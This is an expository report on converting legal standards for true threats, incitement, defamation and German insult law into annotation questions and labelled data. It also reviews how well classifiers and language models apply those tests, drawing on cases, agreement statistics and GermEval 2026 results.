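| True threat | The target is a particular person or group | Message, conversation | Names, tags, whom the post answers |
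| True threat | The speaker was at least reckless (a condition for punishment) | Speaker's mind | Warnings he received, what he told others |
| Incitement | The speaker advocates lawless action | Message, conversation | Wording, tone, whom he addressed |
| Incitement | He intends to produce that action | Speaker's mind | Plans, instructions, private messages |
| Incitement | The action is imminent | Message, outside world | "Now" or "later", where the crowd is |
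| Incitement | The action is likely | Outside world | The audience's mood, size and means |
| Defamation | The statement asserts or implies a fact | Message, conversation | Wording, type of publication |
| Defamation | It is about the claimant | Message, outside world | Names, what readers already know |
| Defamation | It is false | Outside world | Records, witnesses |
| Defamation | Someone else received it | Outside world | Recipients, viewing records |
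| Defamation | It harms the claimant's reputation | Message, outside world | The accusation, the community's reaction |
| Defamation | The speaker was at fault | Speaker's mind, outside world | Notes and sources, whether the claimant is a public figure |

The message provides no evidence for six of the fourteen elements, and every test includes at least one of those six. Because a message must meet all the elements of a test, the words can often rule a category out but can rarely establish it. For example, the words of a soup recipe are enough to show that it is not incitement, while "Go in and get them now" might be incitement, depending on whether anyone is standing outside a building.

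### A ceiling on accuracy

A text-only classifier receives only the words of one message, so it cannot distinguish between identical messages. This puts a limit on its accuracy that can be calculated exactly.

Suppose that "You're dead tomorrow" is a true threat in 30% of the situations in which people send it, and that in the other 70% it comes from friends, opponents in a video game and so on. A classifier that always answers "not a threat" is right 70% of the time, and one that always answers "threat" is right 30% of the time. One that answers "threat" at random in a fraction *q* of cases has an expected accuracy of 0.3*q* + 0.7(1 − *q*), or 0.7 − 0.4*q*, which is highest when *q* is zero. In general, if a share *p* of the copies of a sentence are true threats, the best possible accuracy from the words alone is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

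Neither more training data nor a larger model will raise this limit. With a million labelled copies of the sentence, a model could learn that 30% are true threats rather than 29%, but it still could not tell which ones. An operator who flags every copy would catch all the true threats, but 70% of the flags would be wrong.

The ceiling can be hard to notice in overall figures. Suppose 200 of 10,000 messages are copies of ambiguous sentences like this one, 60 of those 200 are true threats, and the classifier handles the other 9,800 messages perfectly. A classifier tuned for accuracy would miss all 60 threats and still be 99.4% accurate. If the other messages contained few true threats, it would have missed most of the true threats in the full set.

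Context can raise the maximum accuracy only if it changes the best label for some of the copies. Suppose half the copies come from gaming chats, where 2% are true threats, and half from private messages between former partners, where 58% are. The overall share is still 30%, but a classifier given the source can label the first half "not a threat" and the second half "threat" and be right 78% of the time. If the shares were 20% and 40%, the best label would be "not a threat" for both halves, and accuracy would stay at 70%. Knowing the source would still help reviewers decide which messages to read first.

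People seldom send identical messages, and a long message carries much of its own context. A three-page letter that describes the recipient's house and daily routine leaves less doubt than three words do, so the limit is tightest for short stock phrases such as "86 47". But the limit also applies to unique messages. For these, the question is how often a message with those words would be a true threat, given everything the words leave open. The words of a message like Evers's leave a good deal open.

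### What context adds

The standard example is the case of Justin Carter (Lidsky and Norbut, 2018). In February 2013, Carter, a Texas teenager, got into an argument with another player of the online game League of Legends and wrote that he would "SHOOT UP A KINDERGARTEN" and eat the beating heart of one of the children. Two months earlier, a gunman had killed twenty children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut. A stranger in Canada took a screenshot and contacted the Texas police, who found no weapons in Carter's home. He spent four months in jail, where he suffered physical abuse, before an anonymous donor paid his bail of half a million dollars. Five years after the arrest, prosecutors dropped the felony charges in exchange for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour.

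Players of the game commonly trade extravagant insults, and the person Carter was arguing with did not call the police. Carter's father said that the next post read "LOL" and "J/K", for "just kidding". Popehat's *True Threats And American Cultural Gulfs* adds that someone had just called Carter crazy and that he began his message by sarcastically agreeing. After that opening, the rest of the message looks much more like a grotesque joke.

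Some of the context counts against Carter. A former girlfriend had sought a restraining order because of his violent and suicidal musings, which a threat assessor would want to know about even if a court would not admit it. The two accounts also disagree about where he was writing. Popehat places the exchange in the game's chat, while Lidsky and Norbut place it on a public Facebook page, where strangers were more likely to see it and he had more reason to be careful. Neither the police nor the prosecutors ever produced the full series of posts. The context a classifier receives will sometimes be incomplete or wrong too.

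Habits of speech differ between platforms and between groups on the same platform. Lidsky and Norbut describe teenagers who write "dead" under a photograph they find cute and "kms", for "killing myself", about homework. A parent could easily mistake either for an emergency. Platform design matters too, because a short post may look menacing outside its thread and a Snapchat message vanishes after the recipient opens it. In January 2017 Indianapolis police arrested a student over a Snapchat message about his school, even though the school said "the content of the threat remains unclear". The police had to rely on a classmate's memory of the message, and no classifier could have checked later whether it was a threat, because the text no longer existed.

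Courts already look beyond the literal words in defamation cases. In *Feld v. Conway* (2014), a federal court read a tweet calling the plaintiff "fucking crazy" alongside the surrounding thread and held that it was hyperbole, not a claim about her mental health. In *Ghanam v. Does*, decided the same year, a Michigan court found that an accusation was a joke partly because it included ":P", a face with its tongue out. Criminal courts have been slower to do this. An English court convicted a man who had joked on Twitter that he would blow an airport "sky high" if it didn't reopen within about a week. The police had taken a week to respond to the tweet, which suggests that it caused little alarm. The High Court reversed the conviction in 2012.

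Emoji can clarify tone, but they are unreliable as evidence. Lidsky and Norbut note that the gun emoji looks like a revolver on some systems and a toy space pistol on others, so the sender and the recipient may see different weapons. Americans use one face to mean laughing until they cry, but some people in the Middle East read it as grief. No authoritative dictionary of emoji exists. A "J/K" or a smiling face is also easy to add, and if a specification treated either as proof of a joke, people would learn to disguise real threats that way. Song lyrics pose the same problem, as Justice Alito argued about Anthony Elonis's rap posts.

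Slang is easier to deal with because somebody usually knows what it means. Courts routinely let experts explain drug slang and gang jargon to juries, and Lidsky and Norbut would let experts explain social media too. An expert can help establish a phrase's objective meaning by describing how a group normally uses it, but this doesn't show that a particular speaker used it that way.

The history between the parties often matters more than all of this. A wife who says "I'll kill you" after her husband boasts of eating the last piece of cheesecake probably doesn't mean it, but a man who says it during a tirade against his estranged former wife might. A classifier could guess the difference if the text included the word "cheesecake", but not from the three words alone.

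### A defence based on context

Lidsky and Norbut propose letting a defendant charged with making a threat invoke context as a defence, which would trigger a pretrial hearing. Prosecutors would first have to show probable cause that the defendant wrote the message, since people can alter screenshots and impersonate one another. The defendant could then present the full exchange and call expert witnesses. The judge would dismiss the case unless there was probable cause to believe that the defendant meant to make a threat and that a reasonable target or member of the immediate audience would have seen the message as one. If the case went to trial, the jury would hear the same kind of evidence, with instructions on how to use it.

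The proposed pretrial hearing is modelled on defamation law, where defendants can often get a ruling on whether their words are protected opinion without the cost of a trial. Carter had already suffered severely from the legal process before any court decided what his words meant, which shows why an early ruling matters. Under the Fifth Circuit's *Burger* ruling, a judge may not settle a disputed context on the indictment alone. A hearing would at least give the judge evidence, but prosecutors would need to show only probable cause, so a genuine dispute about whether the words were role-play would probably still reach a jury.

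The choice of audience is more controversial. If only the immediate audience counts, a speaker can talk the way a violent-sounding subculture talks without being judged by how every stranger reads the post. Lidsky and Norbut acknowledge the opposing view that people who post in public should bear the risk of being misunderstood by outsiders, because outsiders who read a threat against a school are frightened whether or not the writer was joking. Popehat suggests a similar test based on the intended audience, which would not protect a man who sends threats to someone outside his subculture. Carter was arguing with another player, while Elonis and Counterman were writing about or to women who had no part in any game. Drawing the line by intended audience seems better, although it is hard to do for a post addressed to nobody in particular.

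Lidsky and Norbut, writing before *Counterman*, would have required proof that the speaker intended his words to be threatening or knew that they were. The Supreme Court has since required only recklessness, so their test would now protect more speech than the Constitution demands. Their list of relevant context doesn't depend on which mental state is required, and it can be used nearly unchanged to decide what to show an annotator: the platform's design, the exact language including emoji, the tone of the exchange, the likely audience, the customs of the forum, and the posts before and after.

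### Do people and models read context correctly?

A reader can have the context and still misunderstand it. Lidsky and Norbut cite five experiments by Justin Kruger and colleagues (2005), who found that people overestimate how well they convey emotion and tone by email. A writer who believes his joke is obvious may therefore be wrong without being reckless. Lidsky and Norbut also cite a 2016 questionnaire study by Garreth Tigwell and David Flatla, in which people varied significantly in how they interpreted the same emoji.

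In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) gave language models ten short descriptions of everyday conflicts from a questionnaire that psychologists use to study violent behaviour. They asked each model how it would respond if it were a person of a given race, age and US location. They combined six racial and ethnic groups, three ages and six counties into 108 personas, which made 1,080 prompts per model. When the models had to choose from ten responses ranging from "Ignore it" to hitting the other person, all of them consistently picked the most passive ones, whatever the persona.

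After examining the chosen answers, Myers and Gao measured the probability that five of the models assigned to prewritten peaceful, non-violent and violent responses. A violent response ranked highest in 13% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B and in 77% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The probabilities also varied with the persona in ways that did not match research on crime. They generally made 15-year-olds appear less inclined to violence than 25- or 35-year-olds, and the same county could appear violent in one model's results and peaceful in another's. Myers and Gao advise violence prevention programmes not to use language models to detect violence for now.

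This is weak evidence about classifiers. The models were answering as participants in a conflict rather than labelling messages, and the probability of a prewritten sentence depends partly on its style. The models are also small or old by 2026 standards. But the experiment shows a problem with using the context defence as a template for software. Lidsky and Norbut list the age, education, sex and race of the speaker and audience among the facts that affect interpretation. A human expert can explain how a particular group of teenagers talks, but a model given "Black, 15, Denver" may apply a stereotype or overcorrect for one, and its label may not reveal either. Giving the model the thread and a description of the forum's customs carries less of that risk than giving it the speaker's race.

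A direct test of how much context matters would randomly assign annotators, including some from the community in question, to see either the message alone or the whole exchange. If the whole exchange settles the correct label, the share of message-only labels it overturns would be an upper bound on the error a classifier cannot avoid without context, because the best possible text-only classifier would do at least as well as the annotators who saw only the text. The test would need many ambiguous messages, because a random sample would consist mostly of easy ones.

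### Can wording and repetition reveal intent?

Courts infer intent when they convict people, so a classifier might also be able to infer it from what people write. The Supreme Court allowed for inferring intent from words in *Hess*, where it looked for a "rational inference from the import of the language" and found none. Lidsky and Norbut agree that a defendant's own words are likely to be the most compelling evidence of intent.

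How much a classifier can learn from a feature of the wording depends on how much more common the feature is in true threats than in harmless messages. The sentence discussed earlier is a true threat in 30% of cases, or odds of 3 to 7. If writers of true threats include the recipient's home address ten times as often as writers of harmless messages, adding the address raises the odds to 30 to 7, a probability of about 81%. A second feature of the same strength would raise the probability to about 98%, but only if the two were independent. Ten violent messages from one account are not independent evidence, because a role-player or a habitual joker will write all ten in the same style.

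Wording is most informative when the writer states his purpose ("I want you to be scared") or describes how he expects the recipient to react. It is also useful in incitement cases if the speaker tells a particular crowd to do a particular thing immediately, though it doesn't show how likely they are to do it. It is much weaker evidence of fault in defamation, since a liar and an honest but mistaken witness can write the same sentence. Readers can draw these inferences only if they know the writer's conventions. Lidsky and Norbut warn that judges and juries may infer intent from circumstances they have misunderstood, which seems to be roughly what happened to Carter.

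In *Claiborne Hardware* the Court was cautious about inferring a plan from rhetoric. The merchants could have used Evers's speeches to corroborate other evidence that he had authorised violence, but they had none, and the speeches were not enough on their own.

Counterman kept messaging the musician from a new account each time she blocked him, so he can hardly have thought she welcomed his messages. That doesn't prove he realised she might read them as threats of violence. If she had replied that she feared he would hurt her, and he had then sent "Die.", the inference would be far stronger. But a classifier given only his messages would not have her reply, which would be the decisive evidence.

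When many different people repeat a phrase, as they did with "86 47", a violent meaning can become less likely. A classifier that counts repetitions therefore needs account and recipient records to distinguish one sender repeatedly writing to one person from a crowd using a slogan.

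## How is a disputed legal test turned into instructions and labelled examples?

A team that wants legal labels usually splits the test into questions that annotators can answer one at a time. It fixes the jurisdiction and the date of the law, lists the elements, and writes a yes-or-no question for each. It then adds examples that meet the test and examples that don't, chooses annotators, measures how much they agree, and resolves their disagreements. It stores every answer along with the final label.

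### Six questions about an insult

The most useful worked example is German. Sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code punish insult, defamation and intentional defamation. A 2017 law obliged social networks to delete such posts within seven days of a complaint, or within 24 hours if they were plainly illegal. Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch (2019), in *From Legal to Technical Concept*, turned the three offences into a short decision scheme, which amounts to six questions:

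1. Does the post target a living individual or a specific group? If not, it is not punishable.
2. Is it disparaging? If not, it is not punishable.
3. Is it a factual claim? If so, stop, because a court would have to take evidence on whether the claim is true.
4. Is it an abusive insult, which breaks a taboo and does nothing except defame? If so, it is punishable.
5. Does it contribute to debate on a topic of public interest?
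6. Is it abusive criticism, whose main purpose is to offend?

A post is usually lawful if it contributes to public debate and is not abusive criticism, and usually punishable if it is abusive criticism and does not contribute to public debate. If the answers to questions 5 and 6 are both yes or both no, a judge would have to weigh free expression against the victim's honour, and the scheme gives no label.

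The definitions under each question contain much of the law. A school's language teachers and the federal government each count as a specific group, but "men" are too numerous to count as one. "Disparaging" has a broader meaning than in everyday German and includes any allegation of a shortcoming that could lower someone's standing. "Minister M slept during the discussion" is therefore disparaging, but it is also a factual claim, so its labelling stops at question 3. Calling a minister an "asshole" who is lying to everyone is not abusive criticism if the post contributes to a public debate. Abusive insults are even rarer than abusive criticism. According to Zufall and colleagues, the Constitutional Court had recognised only one, when someone called a disabled person a "cripple".

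The scheme relies partly on earlier rulings, because questions 4 to 6 come from guidelines that the Constitutional Court developed over many years. The team nevertheless presents its method as a product of the continental tradition, in which lawyers reason from a written code and can do without earlier rulings. Because the scheme already draws on rulings, the method should carry over to American tests fairly well, though an American team would take more of its questions from judges' opinions and fewer from a statute.

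Question 3 is the scheme's main weakness. Sections 186 and 187 deal with factual claims, so annotators who stop at that question can never find that a post breaks either section. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* required true-or-false labels, so its team resolved undecided steps as "not punishable", on the criminal-law principle that doubt favours the accused. "I saw Mr. A buying drugs yesterday evening" is then labelled "not criminally relevant", even if the writer made it up. A dataset labelled this way would capture insults but teach a model very little about defamation in the American sense.

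Even question 1 sometimes can't be answered from the text. When the MUCnoHARM team gave this question to Google's Gemma-4 26B without examples, its output for 648 of 3,263 tweets was a request for more information. Many of the tweets used pronouns, and a plural "they" doesn't show whether the writer means a government or half the population. Annotators need a third answer, "cannot tell", for such posts.

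### Examples on both sides of the line

Annotators learn where the legal boundary is from examples close to it, but real punishable posts are scarce. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) collected eleven enforceable definitions of hate speech: two from the Canadian Criminal Code, four from the human rights codes of Canadian provinces and territories, and five from the policies of social media platforms. Ten law students applied these definitions to 488 posts, mostly from a collection of toxic comments on news sites, and found 22 violations.

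The team then asked the students to edit harmless posts until they broke a definition. For the later posts, the students had to change less than half of the text, for example by replacing "jerk" with a slur. They produced 179 edited statements, and two more annotators checked each one. These pairs are useful because the two posts share a topic and most of their words, so a model can't classify both correctly just by detecting a mention of immigrants. The drawback is that the edits reflect what law students imagine a violation looks like.

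Posts that fall just short of the legal test are just as useful as labelled examples. In one post from an existing hate speech dataset, the writer asked how anyone could give a loan to "someone who can be deported at will". Luo and colleagues count the post as discriminatory but not as hate speech, because the law they applied requires the speaker to insult, dehumanise or humiliate people directly.

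A language model can produce examples faster. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* had 415 tweets that met the German defamation standard and used GPT-5.4 to write 555 more for training. All the additions were punishable examples, so none was paired with a similar lawful one, and the filter it describes removed only malformed and duplicate text.

For true threats, the best pairs of examples would use the same words in different contexts, such as "You're dead tomorrow" in a game chat and in a message to a former partner.

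### Who can answer the questions?

Zufall and colleagues tested their scheme on 1,100 German political tweets. A fully qualified lawyer labelled all of them and a second lawyer labelled 200. Crowd workers, and student assistants who were not studying law-related subjects, labelled the same tweets with a simplified manual, and the team took the majority of three votes. The table gives kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, for each comparison.

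| Question | Two lawyers | Students and lawyer | Crowd workers and lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living individual? | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Specific group? | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Disparaging? | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Factual claim? | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Abusive insult? | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Public interest? | 0.86 | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Abusive criticism? | 0.68 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| All answers together | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

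The lawyers agreed least about abusive criticism, which German courts may also disagree about. The bottom row counts a match only if every answer is the same. Agreement on the final label was probably higher, because two people can disagree about whether a post is disparaging and still both conclude that it is lawful.

One mistake can also affect later answers, since an annotator who wrongly decides that a post targets nobody stops there and skips up to five later questions. The lawyers agreed on 87% to 99% of tweets, depending on the question. If disagreements on different questions had been independent, the lawyers would have agreed on every answer for about 60% of tweets. They did so for 82%, so their disagreements were concentrated in a minority of posts. A project can find such posts by having two people label a sample, then have its lawyers focus on them.

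The paper calls the students' results encouraging, which seems right for the early questions but too generous for the later ones. Students recognised fairly well whether a tweet was about an individual, and that question alone rules out many posts. Of 844 tweets that earlier annotators had marked as offensive, the lawyer cleared about half because they targeted nobody the law protects. But the students could not reliably identify abusive criticism. They also defined "disparaging" too narrowly, treating sentences like "I am not sure whether John knows what he's doing" as harmless. A few more examples in the manual might correct that error, because it always goes in the same direction.

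A later experiment tests more directly whether splitting up the law helps. EU law requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022) reduced this to two main questions, whether a post targets a protected group and whether it incites hatred or violence against that group. Before building the full dataset, they ran a trial with 156 posts, which were invented because the German prosecutors judging them would have had to open an investigation into any real post they found punishable.

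The prosecutors relied on their training instead of the questions and agreed closely with one another. Laypeople who had only the text of the German statute agreed very little. Laypeople who answered the separate questions agreed more, and their judgements were closer to the prosecutors'. Because all the groups judged the same kind of post under the same statute, this is better evidence for the method than any comparison between datasets.

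Agreement was more mixed on the full dataset. Kappa between the two lay annotators, and between each of them and a lawyer, was 0.52 to 0.70 on the two main questions but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether a post was punishable. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agreed on the facts and disagreed on the interpretation. That can't fully explain the drop, because the final label followed automatically from the earlier answers. Some of the drop must come from combining two imperfect answers, and some from the rarity of punishable posts, which were only about 4% of the total.

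Rarity makes kappa unstable, as its formula shows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people each mark 4 posts out of 100 as punishable and have 2 of them in common. They agree on 96 posts. They would be expected to agree on about 92% by chance (0.04² + 0.96²), so kappa is 0.48. It would be 0.74 with 3 posts in common and 0.22 with 1. The lawyer labelled 101 posts, so a disagreement over one or two of them could have changed the figures a lot. Teams should publish the counts as well as the kappa, and should ensure the sample for measuring agreement contains enough positive cases.

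An earlier version of the project applied Germany's own, broader law, section 130 of the Criminal Code. Zufall, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the legal concept of 'Incitement to Hatred' as an NLP task*, report annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.55 to 0.78 on whether a post contained any of the attacks that the section lists, but 0 to 0.39 on whether the attack was "inciting hatred". If any one of several acts is enough for the offence, annotators can answer a single question that covers them all without changing the final label.

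Legal training does not guarantee agreement either. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave three people with backgrounds in criminal law, criminology and European law the texts of the Greek, Italian and UK hate speech laws. Each judged whether 100 hateful English tweets were prosecutable under each country's law, which took about ten hours. The average kappa was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian and 0.43 for UK law. One reason for the disagreement may be that the experts had the whole statutes and no list of questions, though the laws and the tweets also differ from the German ones. The experts found it especially hard to judge from a tweet alone whether it could incite violence.

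### Settling disputes and storing answers

Luo and colleagues settled disputes by majority vote among at least three law students to simulate a court decision, although Canadian criminal juries have to be unanimous. Before the vote, the students had agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62. Alpha works much like kappa but allows for more than two annotators. Voting takes little effort and is reasonable when somebody has simply misread a post, but it is a poor way to settle a question that the specification should have answered.

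One tweet that Korre and colleagues studied read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts saw no clear racial motive in the words. The third considered the date, the political climate and the planned wall on the Mexican border, and called the tweet prosecutable. A vote would settle the label two to one, but the same dispute would recur with the next such tweet. The experts disagreed about whether to use background knowledge, so the remedy is to decide whether annotators should use it, write that rule into the instructions and relabel the affected posts.

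Each stored record should therefore contain the message, the context that annotators saw, the jurisdiction, the date of the rule, each person's answer to each question with a short reason, and the final label. Two readings of section 130 show why the separate answers matter. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, von Cossel (2026) discusses a post that calls for "potatoes", slang for Germans, to be wiped out. He treats Germans as a protected group but finds no offence, because an attack on the majority is unlikely to disturb the public peace. Zufall and colleagues' 2020 scheme also finds no offence in attacks on Germans, but because it does not count a majority as a protected "section of the population". Both readings produce the same final label, but a new ruling on public peace could change the label under von Cossel's reading without affecting the other.

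Teams that keep only the final label may have to relabel their data later to recover the answers behind it. The organisers of the German competition released only final labels, so a member of the MUCnoHARM team had to go through 797 tweets again, question by question. The annotator stopped as soon as an answer decided the outcome, so the later questions had few answers, and only ten tweets counted as abusive insults. Having annotators answer every question costs more, but a team needs the extra answers to train or test a model on a single element.

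### A short specification for true threats

The specification below covers true threats under the First Amendment as the Fourth Circuit applies it as of 5 December 2026. It is an illustration based on the rulings described earlier, and a lawyer would have to check it before use. Annotators see the message, the thread and any earlier contact between the parties. They answer every question with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell".

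1. Does the message state or imply that someone will suffer unlawful physical violence?
2. Is the target a particular person or group?
3. Does the speaker state or imply that he will commit or arrange the violence? Answer "no" if he only urges the public to commit it, and "unsettled" if he is addressing followers who might obey him.
4. Would an ordinary recipient who knows the context take the statement seriously? Neither an "if" nor a "just kidding" decides this alone.
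5. Did the speaker know, or consciously disregard a substantial risk, that others would take his words as threatening violence?

A message is a true threat if the answers to questions 1 to 4 are all "yes". If any of them is "no", the message is not a true threat. Any other combination leaves the label undetermined. Question 5 is used only to decide whether the state may punish the speaker, in line with *Counterman*.

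The annotators' manual would add a pair of rulings under each question where possible. For question 4, *Watts* is a "no" and *Lockhart* is a "yes", although the remarks in both cases were conditional.

Three invented messages show how the questions work. In the first, someone writes "I'll shoot up the office tomorrow" in a staff chat, and the annotators see only that line. In the second, someone posts "Somebody has to shoot Councillor Reed" on a public page. In the third, a witness has told a defendant she fears he will hurt her, and he then writes to her, "Testify on Monday and I'll make sure you never get home."

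| Question | Office | Councillor | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unlawful violence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Particular target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Speaker will commit or arrange it | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Serious to an informed recipient | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Yes |
| 5. Speaker aware of the risk | Cannot tell | Cannot tell | Yes |
| True threat? | Undetermined | No | Yes |

Annotators need to see the rest of the thread to label the office message. The answer to question 4 would be "no" if colleagues were planning a water-pistol fight, but "yes" if the writer had just lost his job and posted a photograph of a rifle. In the councillor example, more context about tone would make no difference, because the answer to question 3 already rules out a true threat. The post might still be incitement, which annotators should assess with a separate set of questions, and a platform may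 well want to remove it anyway.

### Four ways to record a split between courts

Suppose the leader of a small sect tells his followers online that one of them must kill Reed. Under the Tenth Circuit's ruling in *Wheeler*, this can be a true threat. The Fourth Circuit's ruling in *White* suggests it is not, though James Comey's prosecutors are asking a court in that circuit to rely on *Wheeler*. This conflict makes it unclear what annotators should enter for question 3.

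They could enter one label per jurisdiction, with "yes" for the Tenth Circuit and "unsettled" for the Fourth. This is the most accurate record, and a later ruling can confirm or refute each entry. It also shows differences that a single label would hide. Korre and colleagues found, for example, that most of their tweets fell outside the Italian law because it does not cover gender. The extra work is limited because only question 3 needs more than one answer. The operator still has to know which law governs a message, which is difficult when the sender and recipient live in different places.

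Another option is to apply the strictest rule and enter "yes" if any court would restrict the speech. Luo and colleagues did this for their main label, which counts a post as positive if it breaks at least one of the eleven definitions. A company that wants one rule everywhere may find this convenient. But the rule of the least tolerant court then governs speech that is lawful elsewhere, and in Luo's data a positive label may mean that a post is a crime in Canada or merely that it breaks TikTok's policy. (They also stored which definitions each post broke, so a user can separate the two.)

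Korre and colleagues turned their three experts' votes into a scale, with "prosecutable" if all three said yes, then "likely", "unlikely" and "not prosecutable". Under Greek law, 48 of the 100 tweets were rated "likely" or "unlikely". The scale preserves disagreement that a majority vote would discard, but it is not a probability of conviction, because one vote in three does not mean that a court would convict in a third of such cases. A probability would also be ambiguous, since 50% could mean that two circuits have firmly opposite rules or that a single court has never considered the point.

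Annotators can also label a message "unsettled" and refer it to a person. This reflects the state of the law and suits rare messages with serious consequences, but it fails if annotators use the label for every difficult message. In Luo and colleagues' data, 5.7% of the original posts were labelled "Unclear", which meant that the students could not work out the meaning of the text without more context. Missing context and unsettled law need separate codes, because a reviewer can look up a missing thread but can only apply the organisation's default where the law is unsettled.

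The best arrangement is to store one answer to the disputed question for each jurisdiction, with "unsettled" where a jurisdiction has no clear rule. A program can use those answers to work out the strictest label or the share of jurisdictions where the answer is yes, but nobody can recover the separate answers from a single strict label or a percentage.

### Why verdicts make poor labels

Court rulings are a limited source of labels because there are few of them and the messages they cover are not a representative sample. Zufall and colleagues turned to annotation partly because few decisions under section 130 were available. German insult cases usually go ahead only if the victim applies for a prosecution, as the MUCnoHARM team points out, so whether a post reaches a judge depends on how the victim reacts. In the United States, many defendants accept plea deals, as Justin Carter did, and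 his plea is very weak evidence of whether his League of Legends post was a true threat.

A verdict also gives a single result for all the elements together. A jury that acquits may have thought that the message was a joke, that the defendant never realised how it sounded, or that somebody else wrote it. A model trained on the acquittal would learn to label the words harmless in all three cases.

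Appeals can also distort the labels, because they are often decided on procedure or on a single element of the offence. Billy Counterman won on his mental state alone, so "not a true threat" would be the wrong label for his messages. The Fifth Circuit revived the charge against James Burger on a procedural point, so a program that treated the prosecution's win as proof of a threat would also be wrong.

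A team cannot assume that a post is illegal because it appears in a judgment. Zufall and colleagues gathered 80 posts by searching for hateful material that had appeared in court decisions, and their annotators judged only about 6% punishable under the EU minimum standard. Germany protects more groups than that standard requires, and some of the decisions may have concerned other offences or ended in acquittal.

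Written opinions are much more useful than outcomes if a team reads them one element at a time. The team can record a "no" to question 3 of the specification above from *White*, and a "no" to question 4 from *Watts*, without needing either case to answer the other questions. A few dozen such answers would be too few to train a model, but they would be a good test of whether annotators or a model apply the specification as the courts would.

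## How accurately do current models apply legal tests?

The most detailed experiments with legally labelled posts are German and cover insult and incitement to hatred. A general-purpose model given only the title of a statute flags far too many posts. Training a model on labelled posts, or having it answer one legal question at a time, removes many false alarms but usually makes it miss more offences.

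### Reading the scores

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number called F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the average of the two is 0.5.

GermEval uses macro F1, the average of the F1 for punishable posts and the F1 for lawful ones. Most classifiers do well on lawful posts because there are so many of them, so macro F1 is usually much higher than the F1 for punishable posts alone. About 13% of the tweets in GermEval's 2026 insult and defamation task are punishable. A program that labelled every tweet lawful would find none of them and still have a macro F1 of about 0.47.

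### Training on labelled posts

Nobody has to explain the law to a model that learns from labelled posts, but it needs enough punishable examples.

Zufall and colleagues trained a German version of BERT, a small, early language model, on about 1,000 posts, of which only 40 were punishable under the EU's minimum standard on incitement. The model reached an F1 of 0.39 on the punishable posts, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.28. One post that it wrongly flagged repeated the word "DEPORT" without naming any group. Another called for violence against gay men, whom the EU standard does not protect. The model had apparently learned to recognise violent language better than to recognise whether a post targeted a protected group.

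The team then trained separate models for the target and the conduct and combined their outputs with a fixed rule. F1 rose only to 0.42. The model for "inciting hatred" had 14 positive examples and an F1 of 0.11, so splitting the test into elements did not help much when one element was too rare to learn.

Later systems have done much better on a different offence. GermEval 2026 was the second edition of the competition on harmful German tweets. *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials*, the announcement by the host conference KONVENS, lists insult and defamation among the competition's four tasks. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* describes the system that won all four. The system takes a majority vote among nine trained models, in three groups of three. The models in a group share a base model and a training method but learn from different portions of the data. The groups differ in base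 model, training method or both, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

The vote reached a macro F1 of 0.830 for insult and defamation on 577 hidden test tweets. If about 13% of those tweets were punishable, as in the training data, this corresponds to an F1 of about 0.70 on the punishable ones. For example, a classifier would get that score if it found 70% of the punishable tweets and 30% of its flags were wrong.

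The Nuremberg team also tested its models with prompts alone, using a program to search for the best wording. Every model did better with training than with prompting on every task. For the largest model, with 128 billion parameters, the gap on insult and defamation was 13 points of macro F1 (on a scale of 100). However, the team trained 469 models for the four tasks, which took roughly 4,000 hours of GPU time.

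Part of this advantage may come from learning the annotators' habits, whether or not the annotators applied the law correctly, because the test labels follow the same scheme as the training labels. All the tweets come from one right-wing extremist network, and the team warns that its system would need new validation on any other platform or under any other law.

### Prompts, examples and separate questions

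*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* compares several ways to prompt a model on the same task. The team used the 3,263 labelled tweets from the competition and gave models four levels of legal instruction:

- the numbers and titles of sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code;
- a short description of what counts as an offence;
- all six questions of the annotators' decision scheme in one prompt;
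- each question in a separate call, with a program working out the label from the answers.

The team tried each level with and without eight labelled tweets as examples. In most versions, a program picked different examples for each new tweet, such as the labelled tweets most similar to it. The table shows some of the results, with precision and recall calculated for the punishable tweets.

| System | Precision | Recall | Macro F1 |
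|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, titles only, no examples | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.440 |
| Gemma-4 26B, titles only, no examples | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.630 |
| Copying the label of the most similar tweet | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5.5, separate questions, retrieved examples | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.716 |
| Gemma-4 26B, six questions in one prompt, retrieved examples | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.733 |
| Gemma-4 E4B, trained on the labels | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.741 |

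Given only the titles, GPT-5.5 had a slightly lower macro F1 score than a program that always answers "lawful", but that score doesn't show how their errors differ. GPT-5.5 flagged too many tweets, about two-thirds of the whole set, but found every punishable one, while the program would miss them all. A police unit that has to read every tweet could have used GPT-5.5 to discard the remaining third without missing an offence, at least on this data.

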